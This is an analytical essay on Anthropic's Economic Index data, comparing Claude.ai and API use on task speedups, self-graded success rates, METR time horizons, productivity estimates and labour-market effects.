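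METR then compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 estimates by its staff. The correlation was 0.83. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and usually longer. The staff's figures were also estimates, so the study can't show which were more accurate.

The resulting speedups ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 times, depending on the person. METR considers these a soft upper limit on its staff's productivity gains, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped and do their own specialised work faster than a generic engineer would. In a sample from one staff member, jobs that would not have existed without AI made up about 47% of the estimated human time.

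The January average speedups of 12 and 20 are near or above the top of METR's range. The comparison is loose because most Claude.ai use isn't programming. The January speedups are also less reliable because Anthropic had Claude estimate the task times both with and without AI, while METR measured one of them. Anthropic's basic speedup gives Claude full credit for tasks it failed, which makes the figures less reliable and too high.

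METR has since tested Claude's time estimates more directly, as part of the project in which Anthropic let outside groups study Claude use. METR compared the estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic reports that the two correlated but gives no figure, and the analysis is unfinished.

Measured times can also contradict people's expectations of a speedup. In METR's early 2025 trial, which randomly assigned developers' tasks to be done with or without AI, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The AI tools used in that trial are now old. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) judged that AI was probably speeding developers up more by then, but called its new data very weak evidence of the size of the change. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people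 who ran several AI agents at once.

### How schooling changes speedup and success

On Claude.ai, the speedup is about 9 times for prompts that require a high school education (12 years of schooling) and about 12 times for those that require a college degree (16 years). The speedup is higher on the API at every education level. Anthropic suggests this could be because API records are single exchanges, or because businesses pick tasks that suit automation.

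On Claude.ai, the success rate falls slightly, from 70% for tasks that require less than a high school education to 66% for college-level tasks.

The Claude.ai clusters about software development and personal life show the same trade-off between time saved and success. A software request would take a person 3.3 hours alone, and a personal one would take 1.8 hours. Both take about 15 minutes with Claude, which is about 13 times faster for software and 7 times faster for personal requests. But Claude judged only 61% of the software requests successful, compared with 78% of the personal ones.

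Even after adjusting for the chance of success, Anthropic finds larger speedups on harder tasks. Multiplying the speedup by the success rate gives 7.9 for college-level prompts (12 × 0.66) and at most 6.3 for high-school-level prompts (9 × 0.70).

This assumes that a failure merely shrinks the benefit. Suppose instead that a person tries Claude and, if it fails, does the whole task alone. With a time alone of *T*, a speedup of *s* and a success rate of *p*, the expected time is *T*/*s* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so the effective speedup is

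1 / (1/*s* + 1 − *p*)

College-level and high-school prompts then both have an effective speedup of about 2.4, so harder tasks no longer have an advantage. Personal requests (2.8) overtake software requests (2.1), and Claude.ai (2.4) overtakes the API (1.8).

The formula is deliberately harsh, since a failed draft often contains something usable and a second attempt may be quick. It also treats every task as average. Even so, it shows how much the API's larger speedup depends on what its 49% success rate means. The figure of 20 would be very misleading if half of the requests really failed and people had to redo the work.

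### Success on longer tasks

Anthropic also plotted success against the time a person would need to do the task without AI. On the API, success falls from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. The straight line Anthropic fitted to the data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success declines much more slowly, and the line would cross 50% at about 19 hours.

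The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation, so a small error in the slope moves it by many hours. For example, a line that starts at 70% and reaches 50% at 19 hours falls by about one percentage point per hour. If the true decline were 1.5 points per hour, the line would reach 50% at 13 hours, and if it were 0.75 points, at 27 hours. A straight line also can't be right for very long tasks, because it eventually falls below zero.

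Each point behind the two lines is an average for one O*NET task with at least 100 records. A task such as correcting errors in software might average three hours because it mixes ten-minute fixes with week-long ones. The lines show that Claude succeeds less often on types of work with longer average times. Its success could fall more steeply between short and long jobs of the same type, which the lines don't measure.

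The API figures also appear inconsistent. A line that falls from 60% success for half-hour tasks to 50% for 3.5-hour tasks would be at about 56% for tasks of 1.7 hours, the API average, but average API success is only 49%. The most likely explanation is weighting. If each O*NET task counts once in the line, a very common task with poor results can lower the overall average a lot while barely moving the line. In that case, a line weighted by traffic would cross 50% well before 3.5 hours.

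### METR's task horizon

Anthropic compares these crossings with METR's task horizon, a widely cited measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the AI works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

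METR gives every model the same set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks, it paid skilled professionals to attempt them and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI agent then gets six attempts at each task, mostly with automatic scoring. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h*, the chance is one half.

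METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of succeeding on every two-hour task.

The January report quoted METR horizons of 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. These long tasks were soon too few, and by May METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

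METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the current horizon at about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that is 20 times the figure for Sonnet 4.5. METR's update also covers work that needs judgement, where models do worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

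METR's 2-hour horizon is still the right comparison for November 2025, because most of the sampled use ran on Sonnet 4.5. The API's 3.5 hours is 1.75 times as long, which may not be a real difference. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. The Claude.ai figure of 19 hours is more than nine times METR's, too large a gap for these errors to explain.

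In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore a much bigger achievement than one from 3 to 30 minutes.

### Real work at other companies

Real use does not always produce longer horizons than benchmarks do. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers show the opposite pattern. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

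| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents still failed slightly more than half of the tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours. At about the same time, the best models' time horizon on METR's benchmark was a week. OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks changed, so its researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

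Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% success. He estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). His benchmark figure is extrapolated from a broader index of AI capabilities, but even a large error in it would leave a wide gap.

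OpenAI's success rates are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. In November 2025, about 45% of API requests for tasks of five hours or more counted as successful. Four months later, and probably with newer models, OpenAI's agents completed 13% of tasks that take 4 to 8 hours. Research is harder than much of what businesses send to an API, and OpenAI counted a task as completed only if it needed no human help. But a gap this large suggests that Anthropic's method is more lenient, that Claude overestimates how long API tasks take, or both.

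### Correction by users

Anthropic suggests that success is higher on Claude.ai, and falls more slowly as tasks get longer, because people there can correct Claude as they go. A user who wants a twelve-month budget can check the first month, point out that the rent is missing, and then ask for the rest.

A few corrections could produce a gap of this size. If Claude succeeded on 49% of first attempts and every user whose attempt failed tried once more with the same chance, the success rate would be 1 − 0.51², or 74%, which is more than the 67% on Claude.ai. Real second attempts are less likely to succeed, because whatever made the task difficult the first time is still there.

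The Stanford group in Anthropic's outside-access project found some support for this explanation. Friction was common when people worked with Claude, but it often helped them clarify what they wanted and refine the result. The longer time people spend with Claude on Claude.ai, 15 minutes against 5 through the API, also fits. The 67% success rate describes Claude and its users together, because a success that took nine corrections counts the same as an immediate one.

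### How users choose tasks

Unlike METR, which assigns tasks, the Economic Index covers tasks that Claude's users chose themselves. If people avoid requests they expect to fail, success rates will be higher than they would be on a random sample of work.

This selection can also make success appear to fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose Claude would succeed on 70% of all one-hour tasks and 30% of all ten-hour tasks. If people try Claude on any short task but only on the most promising long ones, they might see success rates of 70% and 60%. A straight line through those two points would give a horizon of 19 hours, even though Claude would fail on 70% of randomly assigned ten-hour tasks.

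The same choices make progress hard to measure. Anthropic points out that users may give a better model harder versions of the same O*NET task. The success rate could then stay at 67% even if Claude had improved a great deal.

Differences in which tasks people choose don't easily explain the API's lower success rate. Businesses spend money building programs around Claude and can test the results before relying on them, so one would expect them to choose tasks that Claude is especially likely to complete. Claude.ai users are more likely to bring tasks they couldn't do alone. It would be odd for companies to keep paying for programs that fail half the time. Some can tolerate that failure rate, for example if their software tests each answer and retries after a failure. But it seems more likely that many of the records Claude marked as unsuccessful were not failures from the customer's point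 of view.

### Claude as judge of its own work

Sonnet 4.5 was mostly grading its own replies. A model that misunderstands tax law may well miss the resulting errors when it grades its own answers. The transcripts also don't show what happened afterward, such as whether the code ran or the customer accepted the refund.

These problems probably raise the success rate on both channels, so they don't produce a gap on their own. But the judge sees different evidence on each channel. A Claude.ai conversation may contain the user's thanks or a complaint that the formula still gives an error. If the user leaves without comment, the judge has to guess. In its study of coding sessions, METR found that GPT-5 tended to assume success when a person quit without objecting. If Claude does the same, it counts people who give up during a Claude.ai conversation as satisfied. An API record ends with Claude's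 reply, so the judge has to rely on that reply without seeing any reaction to it.

### A job that takes twenty calls

Suppose a programmer asks a coding tool that runs on Claude to find out why a billing program charges some customers twice. The tool makes twenty API calls and fixes the bug.

| Calls | What Claude does | Step completed? | Whole job completed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Reads the program's files | Yes | No |
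| 7–9 | Reproduces the double charge | Yes | No |
| 10–12 | Tries a fix that fails the tests | No | No |
| 13–16 | Finds the real cause and rewrites the code | Yes | No |
| 17 | Runs the tests, which pass | Yes | Yes |
| 18–20 | Tidies up and reports back | Yes | Yes |

The same work would be one successful conversation on Claude.ai, but on the API it is twenty records, and their success rate depends on how Claude defines the task. If each record includes the programmer's original request and Claude judges against that, only the last four records succeed (20%). If Claude judges each step separately, 17 succeed (85%).

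The API's low overall success rate of 49% fits the stricter reading better. Suppose that complete, one-request tasks on the API succeed 67% of the time, as on Claude.ai, and that records from longer jobs succeed 20% of the time. If *m* is the share of records from longer jobs, then 0.67(1 − *m*) + 0.20*m* = 0.49, so *m* is about 38%. At that share, unfinished steps would explain the entire gap between Claude.ai and the API. Anthropic hasn't published the real share, which could be far lower.

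Unfinished steps could also make measured success decline with task length. Under the stricter reading, if only the final call shows a finished job, a job of *k* calls has a measured success rate of 1/*k*, or 20% for five calls and 5% for twenty. Longer jobs usually take more calls, so measured success would fall with length even if Claude finished every job. The API's 3.5-hour crossing may partly reflect how many calls a job takes.

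The time estimates have the same problem. If the billing bug would take a person two hours alone and 20 minutes with Claude, the true speedup is sixfold. But if Claude estimates two hours of human work for every record and one minute for the single call in that record, each record shows a 120-fold speedup. If Claude instead estimates only the human time for that one step, the speedup may be about right, but the two-hour job looks like twenty six-minute tasks. The first error would inflate the API's 20-fold speedup, and the second would help explain why its average task seems so much shorter than Claude.ai's.

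## What each sample implies for productivity and jobs

Anthropic used the time savings in each November sample to estimate how much AI could raise US labour productivity, or output per hour of work. The estimate was the same for both samples, at an extra 1.8 percentage points of growth a year for ten years. That would double the growth rate, which has been about 1.8% a year since 2019.

### From time saved to a national figure

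Anthropic developed the calculation in November 2025 on a smaller sample of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. It uses Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that adds up efficiency gains in single tasks according to each task's weight in the economy. If *aᵢ* is the time that task *i* takes a person alone, *bᵢ* is the time with Claude, and *wᵢ* is the task's share of all US wages, the extra growth per year is

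(1/10) × Σ *wᵢ* ln(*aᵢ*/*bᵢ*)

The sum is the total gain, and dividing by ten spreads it over a decade. Anthropic calculates *wᵢ* by multiplying an occupation's share of US wages by Claude's estimate of the fraction of working time the occupation spends on the task. Tasks missing from the sample or too rare in it count as zero.

Claude estimates, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If programmers earned 1% of US wages (an invented figure) and Claude made that task ten times faster, the speedup would add 0.23 × 0.01 × ln(10), or about 0.5%, to productivity over the decade, which is about 0.05 percentage points a year. Because the formula uses a logarithm, going from a 10-fold to a 20-fold speedup adds only as much as going from no speedup to a 2-fold one.

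Anthropic describes the result as an exercise, not a prediction. It assumes that AI won't improve, which would make the figure too low, and that everyone who does these tasks will use AI for them within ten years, which could make it too high. It also leaves out the time people spend checking or reworking Claude's output after the conversation ends. The speedups appear to come from all conversations about a task, so a pupil's homework could affect the estimate of how much time a teacher saves. This is a bigger problem for Claude.ai, where less than half of use is for work.

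Other economists have reached lower figures with the same theorem. *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog, compares Anthropic's estimate with one by the economist Daron Acemoglu and traces the whole gap to the time saved per task. Acemoglu took his savings from controlled experiments. Anthropic cites experiments that found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one in which AI slowed people down, but Claude estimated savings of about 80%. The log speedup is 1.61 for an 80% saving and 0.51 for a 40% saving, so using 40% for every task would cut the estimate from 1.8 points to about 0.6.

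### Fewer tasks, larger speedups

Anthropic attributes the match between the two samples to differences that largely cancel out. API use covers a narrower set of tasks and occupations, which lowers the total, but its average speedup per task is higher.

A rough calculation from the channel averages shows that a modest loss of coverage is enough to cancel the API's larger speedups. The log of the average speedup is 2.52 on Claude.ai (ln 12.4) and 3.02 on the API (ln 20.4). A productivity gain of 1.8 percentage points a year is about 18% over a decade. If every covered task had its channel's average speedup, the covered tasks would need to account for about 7% of US wages on Claude.ai and 6% on the API to produce that gain. Anthropic does its calculation task by task and doesn't publish these wage shares.

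The number of tasks that Anthropic counts makes a much bigger difference. Its estimate of 1.8 points a year includes only tasks with at least 200 records in a million. Anthropic reports in a footnote that lowering the cut-off to 15 would raise the estimate to roughly 5 points, which it calls a mechanical increase because many more tasks are included. A task with 15 records would then count as if everyone in the country who does it had adopted AI and saved as much time as those few users.

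Anthropic chose the 200-record cut-off because it reproduces the 1.8 points estimated from the earlier, smaller sample, in which the privacy minimum of 15 conversations had already removed rare tasks. The January figure for Claude.ai therefore does not independently confirm the earlier one. The API figure is more informative because Anthropic did not choose the cut-off to match it. But Anthropic gives no API estimate for the 15-record cut-off, so the two samples might disagree there.

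### What failures do to the estimates

Claude's mistakes reduce the time it saves. To allow for them, Anthropic multiplied each task's log speedup by its success rate, *pᵢ*, before adding up:

(1/10) × Σ *wᵢ pᵢ* ln(*aᵢ*/*bᵢ*)

The estimated increase in annual US productivity growth fell to 1.2 percentage points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. Anthropic notes that even one extra point a year for a decade would return productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

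The channel averages again illustrate why the API drops further. Multiplying the log of the average speedup by the success rate gives about 1.69 for Claude.ai (ln(12.4) × 0.67) and about 1.48 for the API (ln(20.4) × 0.49). The API's gain per task is therefore larger than Claude.ai's before the adjustment but smaller after it. Anthropic's actual calculation uses a separate speedup and success rate for each task.

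Anthropic's results differ from the illustration. The adjusted Claude.ai estimate is 67% of the original (1.2/1.8), which matches the average success rate. The adjusted API estimate is about 56% of the original (1.0/1.8), which is higher than the average success rate of 49%, and rounding alone can't explain the difference. API tasks that matter more for US wages must therefore succeed more often than the average API record. A few very common tasks with poor results would have this effect, because they would make up a much larger share of the records than of US wages.

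Multiplying the logarithm of the speedup by the success rate penalizes failures only lightly. It treats the API's 20-fold speedup with 49% success as equivalent to a speedup of about 4.4 that always succeeds. If people instead had to redo every failed task by hand, the estimates based on channel averages would be roughly 0.6 percentage points of annual productivity growth for Claude.ai and 0.3 for the API.

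Anthropic justifies the gentler method by assuming that tasks have smaller parts and that workers use AI only for the parts where it helps. This is plausible for a person in a chat window, who can take over when Claude gets stuck, but less so for a program that sends every incoming email to Claude. However, many API "failures" may be unfinished steps of jobs that later succeeded, in which case even 1.0 is too low.

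### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. With a 12-fold speedup, the productivity gain depends on how easily people can replace work that AI doesn't speed up with work that it does. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements and the slow ones limit the overall gain, while above 1 workers can gain by shifting towards the fast ones.

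Anthropic combined the task speedups within each occupation as

*S* = (Σ *θᵢ sᵢ*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *sᵢ* is the speedup on task *i*, *θᵢ* is the fraction of time the occupation spends on it, and *S* is the speedup for the whole occupation. As σ approaches 1, this becomes the calculation behind the 1.8 points.

A home inspector might spend half her time visiting houses and half writing reports. If Claude makes the reports ten times faster and the visits no faster, the formula gives a productivity of 3.2 times her old level at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, it gives 1.8 times, the same as if she did the old mix of visits and reports and finished earlier. At σ = 1.5, it gives 3.9 times, on the assumption that she shifts towards work made up mostly of reports.

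If a colleague of the inspector's had all his tasks become 3.2 times faster, his result would be 3.2 at every value of σ, because he would have no slow task to hold him up and no especially fast one to specialise in. API use is more like the inspector's case, with large speedups on few tasks, so Anthropic's API estimates vary more with σ than its Claude.ai estimates do.

| Extra growth per year, in percentage points | Claude.ai | API |
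|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate (σ = 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Basic estimate, adjusted for success | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Complements, adjusted for success | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Substitutes (σ = 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Every task with at least 15 records (σ = 1) | About 5 | – |

Anthropic reports unadjusted results of 0.7 to 0.9 for complements and 2.2 to 2.6 for substitutes. The table lists 0.7 and 2.6 as the API figures because Anthropic says the API estimates move further in both cases.

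Success rates matter much less when tasks are complements. If the inspector's reports became only five times faster, her overall speedup at σ = 0.5 would fall from 1.8 to 1.7, since the visits take up most of her day either way.

Anthropic doesn't estimate which value of σ is right, but there is some evidence of bottlenecks among its own staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. They conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can achieve. Even so, the company produced more code per person and closed more sales per sales representative as the agents spread.

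### Observed exposure

A productivity gain could mean more output, fewer workers or both. Anthropic's January estimates of how much of each job Claude can do used only the Claude.ai sample. In March, *Labor market impacts of AI*, by two Anthropic economists (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), introduced "observed exposure", a measure of the risk to jobs that also uses API data.

The researchers start from earlier ratings, by Eloundou and colleagues, of whether a language model could make each O*NET task at least twice as fast. A task counts as covered if it was rated feasible, with or without extra software, and if Claude's records show enough use of it for work. Fully automated use gets full weight, and augmentation gets half. They then average across the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time each task takes.

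For instance, if a billing clerk spent 40% of her time on a task that businesses had automated with Claude, 20% on one that people work through with Claude, and the rest on tasks Claude is hardly used for, her occupation's exposure would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 50%.

Anthropic treats API use as a sign of automation, so it raises an occupation's exposure score. Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%. Customer service representatives are second because their main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic, including automated help with payments and billing. Data entry keyers are also near the top, at 67%. At the other end, 30% of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have a score of zero.

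The ranking can't by itself show that API use leads to job losses, because the measure assumes that automated use is the greater threat. US government projections give the measure some outside support. Across occupations, each additional 10 points of exposure goes with 0.6 points less projected employment growth from 2024 to 2034. The relationship is slight, and it is based on forecasts rather than observed employment.

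### The argument from API use to job change

Anthropic's March Economic Index report suggested that as coding tasks shift to the API, jobs involving those tasks could change sooner. The reasoning is that a person who chats with Claude about a task still does part of it, whereas a firm that has built the task into software may no longer need anyone to do it.

A task's growing share of API records works as a warning only if it reflects work that has really moved to the API. The task's share on Claude.ai can fall simply because new users arrive with other requests, as the coding figures show.

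To displace workers, the API also has to take over work that people were paid to do. Sales and outreach, which grew quickly on the API, is a doubtful case. A firm that now sends 10,000 personalised sales emails may previously have sent a few hundred, or one standard letter, in which case most of the new emails replace nobody's work. Automated answers to billing questions are a stronger case, because call-centre staff already answer such questions.

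Even when software takes over a task, employment in the occupation depends on what remains of the job and how demand responds. A support agent who no longer resets passwords may spend the day on disputed charges. In the January report, Anthropic cites Gans and Goldfarb's argument that partial automation can raise workers' income because the tasks AI can't do become more valuable, at least until AI can do the whole job. If answering customers becomes cheaper, firms may also offer support where they had none.

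### Evidence on jobs

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the position was eliminated (Neely, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, 2026). One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules.

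That company's experience roughly fits the argument, since it automated a routine task with software and then needed fewer people. But Anthropic selected these customers, and the published summaries don't separate API use from chat.

Some of the effect may fall on staff at other firms. A Chinese news article on the interviews, 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), reports that nine of the companies had cut outsourced work, including customer service, software development and legal services. If a call-centre worker lost a job this way, the loss would not count as a layoff at the company that adopted Claude, and if the call centre were abroad, it would not appear in US employment data either.

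National data also suggest that any effect begins with hiring. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of US workers with workers who had no exposure and found no significant change in the gap between their unemployment rates since the release of ChatGPT. They estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, the rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. They found no such fall for older workers.

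*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records and found a 16% relative fall in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work. This supports a link between automation and employment, but it is weaker evidence about API use, because the study took its automation labels from Anthropic, which had published only Claude.ai data until September 2025.

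Other studies make the cause less certain. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the decline began too early for ChatGPT to have started it. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, uses Anthropic's usage data for 321 occupations and finds slower real wage growth where exposure was high but no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found changes in employment but little change in pay. Both results could be right if job losses among the youngest workers are too small to show up in an occupation's total.

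Yin and Ogut provide the only direct comparison of the two channels. They rebuilt an exposure measure like Massenkoff and McCrory's several times, changing only the source of the usage shares, and tested each version against US employment data from 2015 to 2024. With Claude.ai shares, more exposed occupations had significantly lower employment after 2022. With API shares, the estimated effect was positive and not statistically significant. If API use were the better sign of displacement, one would expect the negative effect to appear with the API shares instead.

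Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to which occupations use each channel. When they weighted occupations in the original measure by their share of US employment instead of their share of Claude use, 93% of the estimated employment effect disappeared. Their results are a good reason not to treat either channel's exposure scores as a fixed property of an occupation.

They are weaker evidence against the argument about API use, because the employment data end in 2024 and the earliest API sample is from August 2025. The test therefore measures whether occupations with a lot of API use in 2025 and 2026 had already lost jobs by 2024, whereas Anthropic's claim is about what happens to them next.

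Claude users' expectations are also a poor guide to how business API use will affect jobs. In Anthropic's spring 2026 survey of Claude users, respondents who delegated more whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job security. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. These respondents choose what to delegate and often benefit from it. A support agent whose employer routes customers' questions to Claude through the API doesn't make that choice and may never have used Claude.

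## Why the two channels differ

API records show more delegation of tasks than Claude.ai conversations, but lower autonomy ratings and fewer successes. At least five causes could produce such gaps, and how to interpret them depends on the cause. For example, if businesses delegate more because they have different tasks, a consumer with the same tasks might delegate just as much. A gap that comes from how Anthropic divides the records is not evidence of how people behave.

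| Possible cause | Invented example | What the January dataset has |
|---|---|---|
| Different users | Office managers hand over more than students do | No details about users on either channel |
| Different tasks | Sorting emails is more common on the API | Each O*NET task's share on both channels |
| Different behaviour on the same task | A person pastes in one error at a time, while a firm's tool sends the whole log | Automation, autonomy and success for each task, on both channels |
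| Different models | A firm picks a cheaper model than a chat user would | No breakdown by model |
| Different records | Ten turns make one record in chat and ten on the API | Nothing that links API requests to each other |

The dataset can separate the effect of tasks from the other four causes, but it can't separate those four from each other. A difference within one task could come from the people, the models, the records or real differences in behaviour.

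### Task mix and differences within tasks

A standard calculation, which demographers know as the Kitagawa decomposition, splits a gap between two averages into these two parts. Let *sᵢ* be task *i*'s share of Claude.ai conversations and *rᵢ* the fraction of them that are automated, and let *s′ᵢ* and *r′ᵢ* be the same quantities on the API. The gap in automation is then

Σ (*s′ᵢ* − *sᵢ*) × (*rᵢ* + *r′ᵢ*)/2 + Σ (*sᵢ* + *s′ᵢ*)/2 × (*r′ᵢ* − *rᵢ*)

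The first sum is the effect of task mix, and the second is the difference within tasks. The invented figures below give the same overall automation rates as the real November samples, about 45% and 75%.

| Task | Share, Claude.ai | Share, API | Automated, Claude.ai | Automated, API | Effect of mix | Difference within task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 0 | 10 |
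| Explaining schoolwork | 40% | 10% | 30% | 40% | −10.5 | 2.5 |
| Sorting emails | 10% | 40% | 80% | 90% | 25.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 45% | 75% | 15 | 15 |

Half of the 30-point gap in automation comes from the different mix of tasks. The API has less schoolwork, which people rarely automate, and more email sorting, which they usually do. The other half would remain even if both channels had the same mix.

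In its September 2025 report, Anthropic used a related method to compare countries. It calculated how automated each country's use would be if every task there had the worldwide automation rate, then compared the result with the country's actual automation rate. People in countries with little Claude use per person still automated more than expected from their tasks. With the invented figures, the same method would give the API an expected automation rate of 60% (using the API's task shares and Claude.ai's automation rate for each task), compared with an actual rate of 75%.

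Anthropic publishes the task shares and the automation rates by task for both November samples, so readers can calculate the real split. The January report does not give the result, and anyone calculating it has to decide how to handle missing data. Some tasks appear on only one channel and so have no rate on the other. The privacy filter also hides small cells, such as the few validation records for a rare task.

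*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* puts automation in the August data at about 40% on Claude.ai and 70% on the API, whereas Anthropic's own figures for that release are 49% and 77%. The filter may explain the difference, because adding up task-level figures after it has removed some of them would lower both rates. The gap between the channels is about the same in both sets of figures.

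The published occupation shares put a rough limit on the effect of task mix. The API has 16 points more computing and 7 points more office work than Claude.ai, and 23 points less of everything else. That 23-point shift can raise automation by at most 23 points, and only if people always automated computing and office work and never automated anything else. The actual gap in automation is about 30 points. If computing and office tasks were 30 points more automated than the rest, the shift would explain about 7 points of the gap (0.23 × 30).

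This limit applies only to broad occupation groups. Within computing, API customers might have more easily automated tasks, and the rough calculation would count that as a difference within the group. O*NET tasks have the same problem on a smaller scale, so finer categories could show that task mix explains more of the gap.

The August finding was that automation dominated in 97% of tasks on the API but only 47% on Claude.ai, so task mix is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If only the mix differed, a given task would be about equally automated on both channels, and the two percentages would be much closer.

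### Users, prices and models

The best evidence that success depends partly on the user comes from within Claude.ai. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed if the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The difference fell to about 3 points among conversations within the same O*NET task and request cluster, and was about 4 points after further adjustments for model, use case and country. Longer-term users bring somewhat different tasks to Claude, but they also do better on similar ones, perhaps because they have learned to write better prompts or because less successful users have left.

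Anthropic could run the same analysis with the channel in place of the sign-up date. That would hold tasks and models constant, although an API record would still be a single exchange. Outside researchers can't do this with the January dataset, which has only totals. They also can't compare work use on Claude.ai with work use through the API, because for each task the dataset gives the share of records that are automated and the share that are for work, but not the share of work records that are automated.

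How much users delegate also seems to depend on who they are. In Anthropic's spring 2026 survey, the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations. Women also used Claude Code less, which may explain some of the gap. Anthropic has no comparable figures for the people behind API requests.

A few accounts can also distort an average. In the August data, Anthropic found that a notable fraction of Utah's Claude.ai use seemed to be coordinated abuse, and Utah's share of directive conversations was much higher than average. One large API customer could similarly distort the API figures through legitimate use.

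Pricing gives Claude.ai subscribers and API customers reason to approach the same task differently. A subscriber pays nothing extra for a follow-up message, though it counts toward the plan's usage limit. An API customer pays for every token, including earlier turns that the application sends again. If each of ten turns adds the same amount of text and the application resends everything each time, Claude reads 55 units of text (1 + 2 + … + 10) instead of the 10 it would read if each were sent once. Discounts for repeated text can reduce the cost, but a developer still has good reason to put all the instructions into one prompt.

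Price seems to matter less than Claude's abilities when businesses choose tasks. Among otherwise similar tasks in the August API data, those that cost 1% more had only 0.29% less use. The most expensive kinds of task were also among the most common. Anthropic takes this as a sign that businesses care more about what Claude can do well than about price.

Model choice could also explain some of the gaps. In February 2026, people on both channels used the costlier Opus models more often for tasks from better-paid jobs. For every extra $10 in hourly wage, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points on the API, so API customers seem to match the model to the task more closely. If they already used cheaper models for routine work in November, that could partly explain their lower success rate, but this can't be tested with the January dataset.

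### Claude Code compared with chat

Anthropic's June 2026 report contains the closest published test of these causes. It compared Claude Code sessions with chat and Cowork conversations, using the whole session as the unit of analysis on both sides, which avoids the main problem with API records.

Autonomy was 0.37 points higher on average in Claude Code, on a scale from 1 to 5. It was higher for 26 of the 31 types of output that Anthropic compared. For scripts and short pieces of code, the difference was 0.53 points.

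About two-thirds of the average gap (0.25 points) came from people delegating more when they wanted the same type of output, and the rest (about 0.12 points) came from a different mix of outputs. The difference in working style is clearest for blog posts and articles. Anthropic describes the underlying requests as similar, but the median Claude Code session that produced a post or article had one human prompt, compared with 13 rounds in chat and Cowork.

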